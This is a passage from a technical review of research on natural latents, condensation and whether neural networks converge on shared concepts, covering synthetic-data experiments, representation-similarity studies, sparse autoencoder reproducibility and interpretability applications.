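| whether the hidden symbols are pq | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The class label explains none of the dependence between the pairs, because within a class the left symbol still determines the right one. The left hidden symbol mediates exactly but isn't redundant. The last latent corresponds to nothing in the grammar, but it comes closest to a natural latent, because only pq has p on the left and only pq has q on the right. It also gives the best condensation of the three if it contributes to both pairs and we store each pair in full as a private latent. The excess is then 0.19 bits on a question about both pairs and zero on a question about one.

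The mismatch is complete in the instance with 16.8 million strings, which Cagnetta and colleagues used to measure the layers' response to synonyms. At every level, each of the eight symbols has eight rules, and together these rules cover all 64 possible pairs. All strings of eight symbols are therefore possible and equally likely, so the symbols in a string are independent. A constant is then an exact natural latent, and storing each symbol privately is a perfect condensation. The network formed the hidden symbols only because it had to predict the label, so analyzing the inputs alone would not have revealed anything it learned.

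Once we add the label to the observed variables, each hidden symbol mediates exactly between its span (the stretch of string it produced) and all the other observed variables. The span determines the symbol, but the other variables usually only narrow down what it could be, so redundancy still fails on one side. The span is also the obvious contribution set, but we generally need most or all of it to recover the symbol, whereas perfect condensation requires that we can recover the symbol from any single member.

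### From labels to predicting the next symbol

Language models learn from text without class labels, so Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025) trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the others. This setting is better for comparison with the theories, because any hidden structure must show up as dependence among the observed symbols.

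To predict the last symbol of a 16-symbol string from a four-level grammar, a learner that treats the context as a flat sequence has to consider all 15 earlier symbols. If it has inferred the hidden symbols, it needs only about five variables, because each hidden symbol makes its span independent of the rest of the string. Transformers learned this in stages, with their error falling in steps as they came to use longer stretches of context.

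The researchers tested the activations with two kinds of replacement. In one, they changed a hidden symbol and everything below it. In the other, they kept the symbol but chose a new rule for it, which changed the visible string. After each stage of training, the first replacement changed the activations, while the second had almost no effect on them.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, went through the same sequence faster. With 16 symbols per level and four rules each, every further level cuts the remaining avoidable error to a quarter. According to the theory, a transformer needs 16 times as much data to reach the next level, while a convolutional network needs only four times as much. A third type of network, whose local filters differed from place to place, was fast at first and then slowed to the transformer's rate, which suggests that convolutional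 networks get most of their advantage from reusing the filters.

Different architectures came to use the same latents, which is some evidence for convergence. But a Random Hierarchy Model has only one hierarchy to find. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier experiments where the data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a flat rule, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the grammar rather than the rule.

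Later work has moved towards real language. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) cite two papers for the prediction that, when data are the limiting factor, a model's rate of improvement depends on how much context it has learned to use: *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026).

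### Tracking probabilities over hidden states

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the full string determines every hidden symbol. In other data, the hidden state often stays uncertain, so a good predictor has to track probabilities. Suppose that after each of Alice's rolls, someone secretly swaps her die for the other one with probability 0.1. This is a hidden Markov process, in which a hidden state changes at random and each observation depends on the current state.

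Alice starts out thinking the two dice are equally likely. A high roll raises the probability of the die that favours high rolls to 0.75, and the possible swap lowers it to 0.7 for the next roll. A second high roll raises it to 0.875, and the possible swap lowers it to 0.8. A low roll would then bring it down to about 0.56 after the possible swap. This running probability, called a belief state, contains all the information that past rolls give about future ones. It is a single number for two dice and a point in a triangle for three hidden states, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

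In 2024, Adam Shai and others found that transformers represent these beliefs. They trained the networks only to predict the next token, yet contexts that lead to similar beliefs produced similar activations. For some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and a linear map from the activations can reproduce it.

A belief state mediates between past and future by definition, and the past determines it exactly. But Alice's future rolls don't determine exactly what she believed before she saw them, so the belief isn't redundant. The identity of the current die isn't redundant either. Even an endless run of high rolls would raise the probability of the more likely die only to 0.86, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty.

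If the die were never swapped, the belief after fifty rolls would contain little more than the die's identity, and that identity would be approximately a natural latent. So we should expect a belief state to resemble a natural latent when the data reveal the hidden state much faster than it changes.

### Do networks store independent factors separately?

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network trained on a process with several hidden parts keeps a separate belief about each part. Five hidden processes, run side by side, generate the training data. At each step, three of them each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of symbols is a single token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The network receives only arbitrary token numbers,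 which don't indicate that a token has parts.

A belief about one process's three hidden states varies in two dimensions, so a network that tracks the five processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If it tracks all combinations of hidden states jointly, it needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. By the end, about 11 were enough, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The main network was 120 units wide, too narrow to hold a joint representation, but the result was similar in a network 480 units wide, which could have held one.

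The researchers then varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions used by the five processes added up to 14, and the combined data used 12, so the processes shared few dimensions. This separation began in the network's first step, which turns each token number into a vector.

Separate beliefs lose no information in this setup, so the researchers made them lossy by replacing each token, with some probability, with a random one. An observer who can't tell which tokens are noise has to correlate the beliefs about the five processes, because evidence that a token is genuine affects all five. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. At high noise levels, they later expanded into more dimensions, and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. Recurrent networks also tended to store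 the beliefs separately, though this tendency became less clear in wider networks.

Neither mathematical theory predicts this separation from the tokens. Every token depends on all five processes, so if the tokens are the observed variables, all five processes have the same contribution set and condensation bundles them into one latent. A natural latent could bundle them too. With the five hidden symbols inside each token as the observed variables, condensation would give each process its own contribution set, but the network learned the division without being given them. In 2023, Jenner and colleagues objected that Wentworth's mathematics couldn't divide the shared information into separate concepts. These transformers do divide it, perhaps because doing so uses fewer dimensions, a factor neither theory includes.

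A belief about one process fills a plane and is always active, rather than being a single, rarely active direction, and neighbouring directions in the plane correspond to similar predictions. Shai and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some sparse autoencoder features are active on a large share of inputs.

### Interacting parts and causal tests

Because a linear map can extract information that a network never uses, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, changed the beliefs represented inside a transformer to see whether its predictions changed to match. They trained it on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents, each of which reacts to the other's last action and updates a hidden memory. An observer who starts with independent beliefs about the two agents can keep those beliefs separate, even though the agents influence each other. If one agent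 has three memory states and the other has two memory states and three possible actions, separate beliefs take 7 dimensions, instead of 17 for a joint belief.

A linear map recovered both beliefs, explaining at least 99.2% of their variance. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and the ideal predictions for the altered belief. A partial replacement produced an intermediate prediction. These interventions are much better evidence that the network uses the latent than a successful readout would be, although some of the processes the researchers tried couldn't be steered this way.

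Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process over two sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, so the existence of such a division tells us little. The division matters only if it saves dimensions, and merging some of the visible symbols can destroy the saving. So here, too, the observed variables affect which latents are worth forming.

### Why a concept might be a direction

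In these experiments, a linear map could recover the latents. Language models often represent concepts in a similar way. For example, the vector from "queen" to "king" points in roughly the same direction as the vector from "woman" to "man". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a model with binary latent concepts, such as royal or non-royal, and male or female.

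In their model, the next token reveals the value of every concept, while the context fixes only some of them. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Like a real language model, the network assigns a vector f(x) to each context and a vector g(y) to each token, with

P(y|x) proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)). If gender is independent of the other concepts, these odds equal those of "man" against "woman" in every context x that does not determine gender. The vectors g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) then have the same dot product with f(x) in all these contexts, so they can differ only by a vector orthogonal to every such f(x).

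Concepts in real text are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues give a second reason, based on training. When the context settles gender, the model must give the wrong word a probability of nearly zero. The model computes probabilities with an exponential, which never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the vectors apart. In a simplified version of the problem, the researchers proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, pushes the difference vectors for a concept towards the same direction.

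They simulated worlds with three to seven concepts and random dependencies among them. Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In the language model LLaMA-2, they compared the direction from French to Spanish sentences with directions for 27 concepts derived from pairs of words. The French-to-Spanish direction aligned best with the matching concept, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations. The assumption that one token reveals every concept is also unrealistic, and they acknowledge that it may fail for real models.

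The concepts that a context fixes, together with the record of which ones are fixed, mediate exactly between the context and the next token. The token reveals the values of these concepts but not which of them the context had fixed, so this mediator fails the redundancy condition. If every context fixed royalty and nothing else, royalty would be an exact natural latent, but gender would not, because the context would leave it open. Both would still be represented as directions, so finding a linear direction for a concept doesn't show that the concept is a natural latent.

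### When data determine the latents

Identifiability theorems state when data determine the latents behind them, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. Without extra assumptions, the data often don't determine the latents. Suppose two independent latents, c₁ and c₂, each follow a standard normal distribution and together determine some measurements. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two new latents that are also independent and normal, so no amount of data can distinguish the originals from the rotated pair.

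Recent theorems get around this by using data from several conditions. Suppose a second condition raises the mean of c₁ by 1 and leaves c₂ unchanged. The natural log of the ratio of a point's probability density in the second condition to its density in the first is then c₁ − ½. Any rival model that fits both conditions must reproduce this ratio at every point. If the rival's latents are independent standard normals in the first condition, and the second condition shifts only one of them, that latent must equal c₁ or −c₁. A third condition that shifts only c₂ would identify c₂ in the same way.

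These ratios also determine when a model can be trusted in a new condition. Two models that agree on all the observed conditions will agree on a new one if and only if their ratios also match there.

The theorems therefore require enough variation between conditions, restrictions on how the conditions may affect the latents, and usually measurements that determine the latents. They don't require a latent to make parts of the measurements independent or to be recoverable from more than one part, so the latents they recover may not be natural latents. Those latents also have no contribution sets unless we divide the measurements into observed variables. Natural latents and condensation require this division but not several conditions.

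### Clusters within clusters

Brill and Carlson's synthetic data represent a taxonomy of concepts (a poodle is a dog), whereas grammars build wholes out of parts (a dog has a tail). *Progress update: synthetic models of natural data* (2025), an earlier report on the project, describes the aim as a simple model of data that predicts the structure of the concepts an optimal AI system would learn, to complement work on a theory of concepts.

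The data come from a model in percolation theory, a branch of physics. The sites of a high-dimensional grid are filled at random, and neighbouring filled sites belong to the same cluster. At a critical density, clusters of all sizes occur, and clusters ten times as large are about 300 times rarer. The hierarchy is built by adding the connections between neighbouring sites one at a time. Each connection merges two clusters, and the merged cluster gets a new latent above the latents of the original two.

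Each latent has a random value. The network must predict a number, called the target, from each point's position. The target is the sum of the point's own value and the values of all the latents above it, divided by the square root of the number of values added. For example, if the whole cluster has a value of 1.0, the subcluster 0.5 and the point itself −0.3, the target is 1.2/√3, or about 0.69.

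On a single cluster of 200,000 points, a network explained 94% of the variance in the targets, compared with 51% for linear regression. Copying the target of the nearest known point also explained 94%. Brill and Carlson trained linear probes to predict each latent's value from the network's activations. The probes did better on the activations than on the raw positions, especially for small subclusters. Networks trained on the Random Hierarchy Model built up the hierarchy in their data layer by layer, but this network showed no sign of doing so, since the probes did about equally well on every layer.

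The targets don't determine the latents' values. If we add 1 to a cluster's value and subtract 1 from the values of the two latents directly below it, every target stays the same, so the network couldn't have learned these particular values from the targets. The probes could learn them because Brill and Carlson trained the probes on the true values and tested them on other points that belonged to the same latents. The probes' success suggests that the activations separate the subclusters well, but it doesn't show that the network computes the latents' values.

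To apply condensation, we could treat each point's target as an observed variable. We then know the contribution sets exactly, because each latent contributes to the points in its own cluster. The latents also satisfy the Markov condition, since their values are independent. But reconstruction fails however many targets we use, for the same reason that the network couldn't have learned the latents' values. In this respect the data are harder than Gillen and Chiang's clustered points, where several points in a cluster give a good estimate of its centre.

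Brill and Carlson call their probing results a proof of concept and say specific claims about the network would need causal interventions. They also suggest training sparse autoencoders on the network's activations. In language models, a larger autoencoder often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, and data with a known taxonomy would let researchers check whether such splits follow the real subclusters.

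## 2024–2026: tests on networks trained on natural data

Nobody has a list of the true latents behind photographs or ordinary text, so researchers can't check a network trained on such data against the right answer. Instead, they compare networks with each other and with people. Discussions of the results often conflate three claims: that different networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, that networks share concepts with people, and that the shared variables satisfy conditions such as mediation and redundancy. Evidence for one needn't support the others. For example, two networks might both sort photographs by the type of camera that took them, and so resemble each other without sharing a concept with people who look at the photographs.

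### Comparing networks by their nearest neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on similarity between networks, proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory in which prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the training data, such as images and sentences.

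Two networks may have different numbers of units, so we can't compare their activations directly. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For every input i, they found the k other inputs with the most similar activations in network A, written N_A(i), and did the same for network B. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the networks have in common:

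score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Identical neighbours give a score of 1. With n inputs, unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave images from Wikipedia to the first and the images' captions to the second.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which means that they shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours across 1,024 image–caption pairs, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference was noise or a real disagreement.

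They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. In an idealised version of this training, the best possible network f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. If beaches and boats each make up 1% of observations, and 0.1% of nearby pairs are a beach followed by a boat, the ratio is 10. When every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the ratio is the same for images as for sentences, so both networks learn the same dot products.

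Real images and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

If all the dot products match, some rotation turns one network's vectors into the other's, so every direction in one has a counterpart in the other. This holds for a direction representing a mixture of boats and beaches as well as for one representing boats, so even a perfect match can't show which variables are concepts. Jenner and colleagues had raised the same problem about mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature.

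### How much of the similarity is real?

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Many similarity measures compare all the distances or directions in two sets of activations at once. These measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and the scores tend to rise with the networks' width. For example, if two networks each assign random vectors to 1,000 inputs, a common measure called centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, gives them about 0.09 when the vectors have 100 dimensions and about 0.5 when they have 1,000. The overlap between nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

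The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to produce a high score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which input went with which, redoing the comparison each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. The convergence seen with global measures then largely disappeared. Vision and language models still matched significantly in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

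*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 204 pairs of models. Agreement between models weakened as the test required their similarity values to match more closely. At one strict setting, 196 pairs still showed significant agreement in global structure, and at a setting ten times stricter, 123 did.

Agreement about neighbours may also overstate how similar two models are. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model can then find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When the ten nearest neighbours were compared, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from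 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language hardly changed. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but not about the details within them. Gröger and colleagues also tested neighbourhoods of about 1% of their collection, so their result is evidence only for agreement about broad categories.

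Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models that score higher on tests of science, arithmetic, logic and general knowledge are no longer correspondingly more similar to vision models. The trend partly continues on tests closer to predicting the next word. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the original link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

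Some of the remaining difference arises because short captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Agreement improved with longer captions but levelled off between 100 and 250 words. It was then only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, by a measure that ranks all the distances. Six language models ranked the differences within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so noise in the fine detail doesn't explain the shortfall.

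These results are evidence against a single shared representation, but weaker evidence against natural latents. The pose of a car is in the photograph but usually not in the caption, so it can't be a natural latent over the two. The theorems are also about information, whereas all these measures depend on how much weight a network gives that information. If two networks both record a car's pose and make, but one gives the pose ten times the weight, the car's neighbours will differ between them even though each network's activations determine the other's. Checking whether we can translate one network's activations into the other's tests the theorems' conclusion more directly.

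### Translating between models without paired examples

Researchers have had some success translating between models when they have matching inputs to learn from. Huh and colleagues cite work in which connecting a vision model to a language model with a single linear map was enough for the pair to caption images and answer questions about them.

Translation without matching inputs is harder. One method trains a translator in each direction and requires that translating a vector there and back recover the original. Translators could pass this test while matching every vector to the wrong counterpart, so the method also needs the two sets of vectors to have similar and distinctive shapes.

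Similarity between two models isn't enough on its own to match their texts. If four texts lie at the corners of a square in both models, eight ways of matching the corners preserve every distance, and without a known pair we can't tell which is right. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that success depends partly on whether each model's vectors are enough to identify the correct matching. Across four collections of captions, another similarity score predicted success better than the overlap between ten nearest neighbours did.

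Successful translation without paired examples would be striking evidence of shared structure and would go beyond the theorems, which don't provide the translation. But Koepke and colleagues point out that the successes between vision and language come from restricted settings, such as image collections with only 100 categories, and say these results don't scale to realistic data.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

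Translating whole vectors still doesn't divide them into concepts. Sparse autoencoders do, so it matters whether they produce the same division each time.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

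In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Among nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

Some of the features that didn't match were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. A single autoencoder therefore misses many features that people would find meaningful.

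These percentages depend on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding more features reduced it. Autoencoders that penalise total activity, like the standard form described earlier, were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Some earlier studies that used the first kind with fewer features had found overlaps above 90% in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

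*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely which features reappear. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features appeared in nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

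Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases or broad meanings, which is stronger evidence for shared concepts than the overall percentages suggest.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. If a concept varies over a plane, as the belief states in Shai and colleagues' transformers did, one training run of an autoencoder can cover the plane with three features spaced 120° apart. Another can cover it just as well with the same arrangement turned by 60°. Every feature is then 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none counts as shared, even though both sets represent the same plane.

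In support of this, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder worked about as well on another. But the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable.

If the explanation is right, the plane is a better candidate for a shared latent than any of the features. Condensation allows for this kind of agreement because it compares bundles of latents without requiring their parts to match.

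There is less evidence on whether different models share features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that matches autoencoder features between language models with different architectures, and Huh and colleagues cite "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. These findings show that some features recur across models, but not that most do. Any percentage of features shared by two models would also have to be compared with the percentage shared by two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds, which can be as low as 30%.

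### Concepts that people recognise

Finding similar structure in two networks isn't enough to determine what either one represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to Huh and colleagues, and connects it to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a feature responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. We could say that it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or that it correctly represents "horse or cow in the dark". Finding the same feature in a second network wouldn't settle which description is right.

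Some agreement with human perception doesn't depend on language. Huh and colleagues built a map of colours by counting which colours occur near each other in photographs, and it roughly matched a map of how people perceive colour. People still influenced the data, because they chose what to photograph and their cameras recorded colour in three channels suited to human eyes.

Researchers often interpret a language model's features by asking another model to describe each feature from examples, then testing whether the description predicts when the feature is active. High scores are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Gerasimov and colleagues note, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also yield plausible descriptions.

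A more convincing test is to change a representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes as we would expect from the human concept. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activation vector h at some layer. A small change to h affects the final layer at the current position and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. If w is the vector that the model uses to score a word at its output, that word's lens score is approximately

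w · (J h)

Averaging identifies the words that h generally makes the model more likely to output, even if the model doesn't output them in the current context. The lens also gives each word a direction at each layer, so the researchers could swap two words' contributions to h and leave the rest of h unchanged.

In one example, a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

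One direction can also affect the answers to several different questions. Exchanging the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. Countries worked best and numbers worst.

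These directions account for a small part of the activity. When the researchers extracted a concept's vector by another method, a few word directions could reproduce only 6–7% of its variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

The model doesn't always rely on this part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this part, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The network evidently uses another representation of the language to continue the text. If so, "the network's concept of Spanish" may not refer to any single variable.

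These experiments are strong evidence that some human concepts have counterparts that a language model uses. They don't show how many of the network's concepts are human, because the lens only has directions for tokens in the model's vocabulary. It can't find a concept that has no word, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses many that take several tokens to express. Language models learn from human-written text, so they are a poor test of whether a learner without that text would arrive at the same concepts. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

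### Applying condensation's score to features

None of this work measures the quantities in the theories. Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (April 2026), the source of the earlier three-token example, comes closest by using condensation's score to compare ways of extracting features from a language model.

Kirchner first trained a four-layer transformer on the three-token data. A weighted sum of its activations identified the topic perfectly. But condensation also requires a contribution set for each latent, and a network's activations don't specify one. The set of all tokens the network has read so far can't serve this purpose, because it is the same for every feature.

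Another option is to delete the topic from the activations and see which predictions get worse. The predictions of tokens 2 and 3 do, but the prediction of token 1 doesn't, because the network has no information about the topic until it has processed that token. This gives the wrong contribution set. Kirchner therefore assigned each feature to the tokens it shares information with, which gives the right set here and a perfect score.

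For the larger experiments, he ran 50,000 windows of text through a model and recorded the activations at the last token. He then extracted a few hundred features in three ways:

- a sparse autoencoder
- principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most
- random directions, as a control

He turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent by choosing a threshold, gave it a contribution set, and kept the most informative ones. Every token also had a private latent that stored it in full, so the features were needed only to save bits compared with storing the tokens separately. He tried a range of thresholds and reported the best score for each method.

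Kirchner checked the methods on an artificial dataset with known latents. It had eight tokens and seven yes-or-no concepts: one for all eight tokens, one for each half and one for each of the four adjacent pairs. Each concept was active 15% of the time. Kirchner packed the seven concepts into six dimensions so that they overlapped and the autoencoder had to separate them. The autoencoder's score was 86% of the way from that of separate storage to that of the true concepts, and it did best with a threshold that made each feature active 15% of the time. The other two methods scored well below it.

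On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, he used the first eight words of each story. The autoencoder again scored best, followed by principal components and then random directions, in both a small transformer and GPT-2. The gaps were smaller than on the artificial data. The autoencoder's top feature detected the opening "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight words. The top principal component detected whether the last word was a function word such as "the" or "to".

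The ranking of the methods changed on a task with a repeated word, where principal components scored clearly better than the autoencoder. Each prompt contained five random words from a pool of 50, followed by the first word again, and the model had to predict the second word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly 75% of the time. The shared concept is the identity of the repeated word, which contributes to positions 1 and 6.

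The reason is that identifying one word out of 50 takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and each method had only four yes-or-no latents. Each autoencoder feature detected one word, such as "gym" or "pen". Four of these together carry only about 0.56 bits, because 92% of the time none of them is active. Each principal component was active for about a fifth of the words, and four such latents can carry up to 2.9 bits. When Kirchner reduced the pool to eight words, the principal components' advantage shrank.

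Kirchner concedes that an autoencoder with fifty features for this concept might have won, but he suggests that one latent would still score better than fifty under condensation. That depends on whether we count the features separately. If we do, fifty one-word features take about 7.1 bits, compared with 5.6 for the word's identity. But Eisenstat's definition bundles latents with the same contribution set into one, and the bundle also takes 5.6 bits. In this experiment, the limit of four latents is enough to explain why the autoencoder lost.

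No method did noticeably better than separate storage in three other cases:

- random 12-token windows of web text
- sentences made from a template whose slots were filled independently
- two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do

The last two are reassuring, since the sentences had nothing shared to find and GPT-2 hadn't computed the sums. The result for web text is a serious limitation, because web text is the most natural data in the study. Kirchner attributes that result to using token positions as the observed variables, which he considers the wrong choice because the third token of one random window has nothing in common with the third token of another. Phrases or clauses might work better, but he hasn't tested them.

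The methods ranked in the same order under every setting he tried, though the size of the differences depended on how he weighted the questions. He says the biggest gap in his work is that he didn't test the theorem that two good condensations agree. To test it, he proposes training two autoencoders with different seeds and comparing their best features and contribution sets.

Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that many individual features wouldn't match. A mismatch wouldn't refute the theorem, which applies only when both sets of latents have a score close to the joint entropy. Scoring better than separate storage or random directions doesn't show that a set of latents meets this condition.

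### No direct test of mediation and redundancy

No published experiment appears to measure whether a latent inside a network trained on natural data satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. Wentworth has described informal attempts to test his broader hypothesis. When he checked a classifier of handwritten digits, a handful of images that the network misclassified or barely got right dominated the results. He later tried to translate features between simple image-generating networks, and said this worked a lot better.

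One proposal in the discussion of his work is to train a network to produce latents that make parts of its input independent, with a penalty for storing too much information. Researchers could then compare these latents with those of other networks, or with the variables scientists use to describe the same data.

Testing features from an existing network would be harder, even after we had chosen the observed variables. If these were the two halves of a document, we could check redundancy, the easier condition, by training one model to predict the feature from the first half and another to predict it from the second. The models' average errors in bits would be upper limits on the two redundancy errors.

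Mediation is harder to satisfy because the two halves of a document share names, facts, style and vocabulary. If they share 100 bits of information, a binary feature can account for at most 1 of them, which leaves a mediation error of at least 99 bits. Such a feature would fail even if it matched a human concept perfectly. The test would need either enough features to explain nearly everything the halves have in common, or observed variables that share little besides the concept.

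## How the theories would serve interpretability and alignment

*Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, describes two ways a mathematical definition of a concept could help people who study or build AI systems. First, to understand a network's mechanisms, we have to translate them into concepts we use. Second, people's values concern things they have concepts for, so an AI probably needs sufficiently precise versions of the same concepts to serve those values.

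### Reading a network

Suppose a researcher finds a unit that responds to a few dozen pictures and wants to know what it represents. A vast number of rules would fit those pictures. But if the unit represents a natural abstraction, and natural abstractions are few and clearly distinct, a few pictures are enough to identify which one. One of the 2023 reviewers of Wentworth's work gave this as a best guess at how the theory would help interpretability.

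The argument works only if the researcher starts with a part of the network that represents a natural abstraction. One possible test, based on natural latents, is to check for mediation and redundancy across parts of the input. The argument also assumes that networks use such variables, and only informal reasons support that assumption.

Condensation could help researchers choose between ways of dividing up the same activations. Two sparse autoencoders may reconstruct a layer equally well from different features. If we treat the activations as the observed variables, we can prefer the features with the lower conditioned score. If both sets score close to the joint entropy on every question, the objectivity theorem limits how much they can disagree, so the choice matters less. This assumes that a network's activations have a nearly perfect condensation, which nobody has shown. Three units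 related by an exclusive-or would be enough to rule it out.

Researchers could also use contribution sets to decide which features to ignore. For example, to check whether a model's advice about a loan depends on the applicant's nationality, they would read only the features that contribute to both. If a contribution set is wrong, they could miss the feature they need. In Kirchner's experiment with three tokens, deleting the topic from the activations gave a set that left out the first token.

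As a second application, *Condensation* proposes designing new networks whose internal variables resemble a good condensation, rather than interpreting existing networks. A commenter raised the standard worry that an AI built to be interpretable won't be competitive. Demski replied that there was at least some hope, because condensation derives interpretability from a kind of usefulness, since well-organised latents make questions easy to answer. But the theory ignores computation, so a network designed this way might need far more computation to use its latents, in which case the worry would stand.

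### The pointers problem

A rough match between concepts may be good enough for describing a network, but it is riskier when used to specify a goal, because a system that pursues the goal may exploit the mismatch. Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and at the time considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

He models a person as an agent who chooses the action a that maximises

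E[u(Λ)|a]

where Λ stands for latents in the person's model of the world, and u for how much the person values each possible state of them. People mostly value things like trees and other people, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes. They also value the true state of these things, not their own estimate of it. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to have had a happy life, even if they will never find out.

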